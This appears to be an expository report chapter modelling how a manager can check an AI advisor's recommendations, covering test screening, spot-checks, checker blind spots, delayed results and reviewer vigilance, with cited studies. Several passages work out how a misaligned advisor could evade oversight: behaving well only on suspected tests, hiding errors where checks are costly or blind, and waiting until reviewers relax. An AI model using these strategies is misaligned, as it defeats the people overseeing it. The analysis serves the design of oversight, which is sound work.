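### Hints about whether a case is a test

Chen and colleagues also let the advisor get hints about whether a case is a test or real. If R is 1 and the hints are right 90 percent of the time, their formulas give the advisor a 35 percent chance of passing ten tests, compared with 0.04 percent without hints. The chance falls to 2 percent for 50 tests and about 0.1 percent for 100, because some tests will look real and the advisor can't behave well in every case that looks real without giving up its goal.

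They prove that with enough tests the manager can screen out nearly all misaligned advisors, however accurate the hints, provided that every sign the advisor might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum frequency. The result can fail if some sign appears only in real use. When R is 1, an advisor that sees such a sign more than half the time can err whenever the sign is present and still pass every test, because it behaves well whenever the sign is missing.

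Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues quote the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 model, which correctly identified a test in early 2025. Models' scores on benchmarks of this ability were still unimpressive that year, but Kovařík and colleagues expected the scores to rise steadily.

### What the result depends on

Screening depends heavily on the assumption that a misaligned advisor would rather go unused than behave well. If it is indifferent between the two, the same calculation gives y = N/(N + 1), so with 1,000 tests it errs about once in 1,001 cases and passes all the tests 37 percent of the time. The manager can't reliably screen it out, though the tests make it err very rarely in use. That may be enough if errors are small, but not if a single error could flood the plant.

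Chen and colleagues also note that tests and the threat of dismissal may both have less effect on an advisor that expects its replacement to have similar goals.

The theory also assumes that the advisor finds its best strategy, which can be very hard in more realistic settings. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 61 decision problems involving forgetting, some of them modelled on tests in simulation. A leading commercial program that guarantees the best strategy could solve only tiny problems. Faster methods handled much larger ones, but they search for strategies that no small change would improve, which may not be the best. Predictions about how an advisor would respond to a complicated series of tests are therefore less certain than the formulas make them appear.

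Finally, the manager must be able to build convincing simulations and judge whether the advisor did well in them. Both are easy for a mathematical proof. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable work, such as planning and carrying out long projects, may be hard to simulate and judge.

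## Recommendations that are costly or unreliable to check

Some advice is much harder to check than the rest. Suppose 80 percent of the manager's decisions concern machine settings, which she can simulate at a cost of 1. The other 20 percent concern repairs, which only an outside engineer can assess, at a cost of 8. Good advice of either kind gains her 10 and bad advice loses her 10. With these stakes, checking a recommendation is worthwhile only if it costs less than the threshold c* = 5.

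| Settings | Repairs | Worst case per decision | Best case per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Ignore | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Check | Check | −2.4 | 7.6 |
| Check | Follow | −2.8 | 9.2 |
| Follow | Follow | −10 | 10 |

Having every repair assessed is a poor choice. If she followed the advice on four repairs in five, chosen at random, and ignored the rest, she would have the same worst case of −2.4 and a higher best case of 8.8. The hard trade-off remains only for repairs, which are too expensive to check, and there each unit she adds to her best case lowers her worst case by one unit.

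A misaligned advisor with the goal of staying in use will put its errors in recommendations that are hard to check. If it gives good settings and bad repair advice, it passes every check. A manager who follows its repair advice then gets 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 per decision, but she would get 7.2 if she ignored that advice.

She can do better if repairs come up often. Out of 10,000 decisions, 2,000 concern repairs. Suppose she follows the repair advice, has the engineer assess one repair in 40 at random, and dismisses the advisor at the first error. She pays about 400 for assessments and loses at most 400 on average to bad repairs. Her payoffs per decision are then about (−0.88, 9.16). The worst case is almost as good as if she ignored the repair advice, and the best case is almost as good as if she followed it without any assessments.

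Spot-checking stops working if an aligned advisor makes honest mistakes. Distinguishing a 4 percent error rate from a 2 percent one takes about 380 checks, which would cost the engineer 3,040, while the 40 extra errors in 2,000 repairs would cost her only about 800. Spot-checking also fails if she faces the decision only once, or if most of the stakes lie in a single repair.

Public defenders, the lawyers who represent people too poor to hire their own, face concentrated stakes of this kind. A case that once had a single dashcam recording may now have twelve streams of police footage, which an AI system could search for them. But a missed clip could decide a case, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) points out that lawyers would have to watch hours of footage to verify the search, which defeats its purpose. A lawyer needs only a minute or two to confirm a clip that the system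 found, but has to watch all the footage to confirm that there was nothing to find.

### How much time people spend on checks

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to figures from Codreanu in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

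About 41 percent of the scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The respondents came from online panels, so the survey may overrepresent frequent users of AI.

The work needed to check a recommendation varies greatly between fields. A proof can be checked against formal rules, but to test a predicted protein function, a biologist has to make the protein and study it in a living system. After interviewing Codreanu, Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that checking a model's output in physical fields "is the experiment". A biologist who would have run the same experiment anyway saves no lab work, though good advice may still help in choosing which experiment to run.

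In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. These figures exclude any checks they made elsewhere.

Review time also limits how much time a better AI system can save. Lijo examined GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. Lijo found that if an expert reviews every output, GPT-5, a model from 2025, could make the work at most 3.6 times as fast, even if its outputs were perfect. The original GDPval study reported an actual speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times, because experts also had to redo the outputs that failed.

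A reviewer could save this time by no longer checking, but first needs evidence that stopping is safe. In Lijo's example, checking was worthwhile only if more than 0.85 percent of drafts contained an error. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below that, the reviewer has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. This holds only if the error rate stays the same, and a misaligned advisor could behave well for 352 drafts and then behave badly.

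Two systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make the final results 76 percent reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

### When the manager can look up everything at a price

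A trade-off can remain even if every check is perfect and the manager never acts on a wrong answer. Suppose she wants to find the least worn of four machines. She knows the wear on machine A is between 1 and 6, and the wear on each of B, C and D is between 4 and 9. An inspection reveals a machine's exact wear. Computer scientists call this kind of problem *explorable uncertainty*, and they compare the number of inspections she makes with the smallest number that would have been enough to identify the least worn machine.

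The advisor forecasts a wear of 5 for machine A and 8 for each of the others. If the forecast is right, she can inspect B, C and D, find that all three are above 6, and conclude that A is the least worn. If she inspects A before she has finished with the others, any machine she hasn't yet inspected could still be below 5, so she needs four inspections instead of three. She therefore has to leave A until last to keep her best-case ratio below 4/3.

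Now suppose the forecast is wrong. The first two machines she inspects have a wear of 8, as predicted, but the third has a wear of 5, and A has a wear of 2. She can't rule out A without inspecting it, so she makes four inspections. If she had started with A, one inspection would have been enough, because 2 is below the lowest possible value for the others. Her worst-case ratio is 4.

No fixed rule can therefore promise both a worst-case ratio of 3 and a best-case ratio below 4/3. Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Augmented Query Policies*, prove the general result with β + 1 machines instead of four. For any whole number β of at least 2, a deterministic rule that never makes more than β times the necessary number of inspections cannot guarantee a ratio below

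1 + 1/β

when the forecast is right. A worst-case guarantee of 2 allows a best-case ratio of 1.5 at most favourable, and a guarantee of 10 allows 1.1.

Without a forecast, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, so at β = 2 the manager improves her best-case ratio to 1.5 without weakening her worst-case guarantee. To go below 1.5, she has to accept a weaker guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Query Policies for Minimum Spanning Tree with Uncertainty* (Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points when the cost of each link is uncertain. It gives methods that achieve the bound exactly for every whole number β from 2 upwards.

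The trade-off remains because the manager uses the forecast to choose which inspections to make, and she can't get her money back for the wrong ones. She doesn't discover that the forecast was wrong until the third inspection, and by then she has paid for most of them. She risks the cost of unnecessary inspections, not the loss h from acting on bad advice.

A decision-maker would risk very little by consulting an AI advisor if she could detect a bad forecast immediately. Suppose that one of 1,000 hidden values settles a question and the other 999 are irrelevant. Searching in random order takes about 500 inspections on average. If the advisor names a value, she can inspect it first. She then needs one inspection if the advisor is right and about 501 on average if it is wrong.

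The bound also doesn't apply to sorting. *Sorting and Hypergraph Orientation under Uncertainty with Predictions* (Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for ranking a set of values that makes no unnecessary inspections when the forecast is right and at most twice the necessary number when it is wrong. To rank all four machines, the manager would have to inspect at least two of B, C and D whatever the forecast, because their ranges are identical, so a bad forecast can't make those inspections useless.

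*Certify the Decision, Not Every Score* (Sui and Tang, 2026) uses predictions only to decide what to test next. Its program chooses the best three of several candidates, which it can test in many scenarios. It tracks the highest and lowest score each candidate could still get, and stops once the remaining tests can't change the top three, so even an adversarial predictor can't make it choose wrongly. On two public collections of test results, it needed 630 of 3,150 evaluations on one and 981 of 2,200 on the other, which were 14 and 18 percent more than the smallest number that would have proved the answer. Without data from past problems, the excess rose to 28 and 37 percent.

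### Errors that a check does not catch

Many checks miss errors. Suppose the manager's simulation misses a share m of bad settings. If she always checks, her worst-case payoff is −c − mh. With c = 1, h = 10 and m = 0.3, that is −4 instead of −1. If she checks each setting with probability q and dismisses the advisor at the first error she finds, she catches each error with probability q(1 − m). At q = 0.1 this is 7 percent, so she can expect up to about 14 errors before dismissing the advisor, instead of ten.

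These figures assume that the simulation is equally likely to miss any error. If it never detects vibration, an advisor that knows this can recommend settings that shake the machine apart, and the chance of catching it is close to zero however often she checks. Always checking then gives her payoffs of (−11, 9), which are worse in both cases than the (−10, 10) she gets by following the advice unchecked.

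Tests on scientific papers show that AI checkers have such blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using several checkers helps a great deal. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An advisor that knew this could recommend a setting and leave out the warning that it is dangerous on older machines.

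The share of errors missed also depends on how obvious the error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test with 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Almost every reviewer caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, averaged over types of error. Two open models designed to review machine-learning papers found less than 3 percent of the errors even in that field.

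Making a check more sensitive doesn't remove its blind spots. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. The simulated AI system flags some types of error for a person to correct but can't detect others. If it flags 60 percent of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target, and if it flags all of them, 21 do. When people also review some unflagged cases in the ordinary way, the numbers rise to 25 and 27. Adding a different kind of check to the weaker system therefore helped more than making that system flag every error it could detect.

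The manager could likewise have an engineer look for other faults in a random sample of the settings that pass the simulation. An advisor that exploits faults the simulation misses would then risk being caught, unless the engineer misses them too.

### Results that arrive too late

A perfect check can also give its result too late. If the manager learns that a setting was bad only after it has wrecked the machine, always checking gives (−h − c, g − c) for a single decision, which is again worse in both cases than not checking. If she faces repeated decisions, the check can still lead her to dismiss the advisor, or deter the advisor from recommending bad settings, but only if enough decisions remain.

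Suppose she uses one new setting a day, and bad ones ruin the bearings after two years. If she later examines the bearings for a random tenth of the settings, the delay can cause as many as 730 errors on top of the usual ten.

She might do better with an earlier, less reliable check. Suppose an inspection after a week detects 40 percent of bad settings. If she inspects a tenth of the settings, each error has a 4 percent chance of exposing the advisor. She can then expect up to 25 errors, plus seven during the week's delay, for a total of 32. However, an advisor that can predict which faults show up within a week could choose only faults that don't, and she would again have to wait two years.

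*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as the detection of signals. Its criteria are whether the people in charge can access and observe signs of trouble, and whether those signs arrive in time. If a single decision could cause irreversible harm, signs that appear afterward come too late. The manager may be able to try the setting on one machine before using it on all of them, which limits the loss much as a partial certificate does. But a trial on one machine would not reveal faults that appear only when all the machines run together.

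### When errors are rare

Human reviewers are also less likely to notice an error if they seldom see one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on vigilance, which has found that people watching for a signal are less likely to detect it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. A person may therefore miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system improves.

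A misaligned advisor has a reason to wait if a clean record makes reviewers less likely to notice errors. Suppose a reviewer checks a tenth of the settings and catches 80 percent of the errors in them when errors are common, but only 40 percent after a long run of good settings. An advisor that errs from the start can expect to make 12 or 13 errors before it is caught, while one that waits can expect to make up to 25. Waiting can therefore help the advisor even if the manager keeps checking at the same rate, which was not true in the earlier case.

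In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people oversee an AI agent that writes computer programs. Each of the 36 participants received some correct programs, some with a fault that caused a visible failure, and some with a silent fault that passed the available checks. The participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, even when highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and others saw such evidence but misread it.

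Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI about when they check its work. One stopped looking closely once a system seemed to be doing a good job. Another said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". It is unclear from the interviews whether this renewed care lasts.

People's own accounts of how they check AI output may not reliably show which mistakes they catch. Many respondents to a representative US survey of 1,503 people said they check AI output, for example against other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). But the participants who missed silent faults had also made checks.

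The manager can measure how often her reviewers miss errors by planting some herself. Suppose she mixes 100 bad settings into their work without telling them which ones, and they find 70. Their miss rate is then about 30 percent, give or take nine percentage points. If they also find seven real errors, she can estimate that there were ten real errors and that three remain. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. But she has to remove any planted errors they miss before the settings go into use, and the reviewers spend time on the planted errors that they could have spent on real work.

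The estimate is reliable only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the 100 planted errors resemble those in real papers. A misaligned advisor would try to make errors that the manager hadn't thought of planting, so reviewers who catch every planted error may still miss the advisor's.

### Why similar workers may rely on AI very differently

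The manager's reviewers also have their own reasons for checking or not checking. In the model that Huang and colleagues applied to chest X-rays, a worker chooses between working by hand, using AI unchecked and checking its output, taking into account the effort each requires. The employer usually loses more from a mistake than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

In the paper's main numerical example, the worker gains 8 from a right result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The worker is right 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI system is right 65 percent of the time. Suppose the effort of working by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 1.2. Working by hand is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.2 = 3.3, and handing the task to the AI system without checking its result is worth 3.1.

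Whether it is better to hand over the task and check the result depends on how good the worker is at finding errors. The table applies the paper's formulas to two workers who differ only slightly in this ability.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the worker would catch with full effort | 35.1% | 35.9% |
| Best choice for the worker | Work by hand | Use AI and check |
| Value to the worker | 3.30 | 3.32 |
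| Right results | 75% | 72% |
| Value to the employer | 7.14 | 6.45 |

Worker B is slightly better at checking, yet delivers more wrong results. For B, the effort saved by using AI narrowly outweighs the extra mistakes. B also checks with less than full effort and catches only about 26 percent of the system's errors. The employer would prefer B to work by hand.

The change is abrupt because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is either all or nothing. The manager's choice between following, checking and ignoring an advisor switched suddenly for the same reason. Huang and colleagues show that the worker's switch becomes gradual if handing over more work gets steadily less attractive.

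A better AI system can also make the results worse. A worker who would catch at most 23 percent of the system's errors does the task by hand when the system is right 65 percent of the time, and is right 75 percent of the time. If the system improves to 68 percent, handing the task over unchecked is worth 3.52 to the worker, compared with 3.3 for working by hand. The worker therefore hands it over, and the share of right results falls from 75 to 68 percent. Workers who are good at finding errors can use the same system to deliver better results than they would by hand.

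None of these workers is careless or misinformed. If they also overestimate how often the system is right, more of them hand over work they should have done or checked themselves. In Lijo's model, this mistake wastes more time than excessive caution. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer who thinks a system is ten times as reliable as it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors, while one who thinks it is a tenth as reliable as it is loses seven. These figures apply when errors are common enough that both reviewers still check.

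Employers can pay workers to check. Huang and colleagues find that a reward for observable checking leads more workers to check the AI system's output and reduces the number whose results get worse. But participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study visibly checked and still missed faults, so an employer who pays for visible effort may get generic checks. Paying workers for each planted error they catch would reward detection itself, at least for the kinds of error the employer thought to plant.
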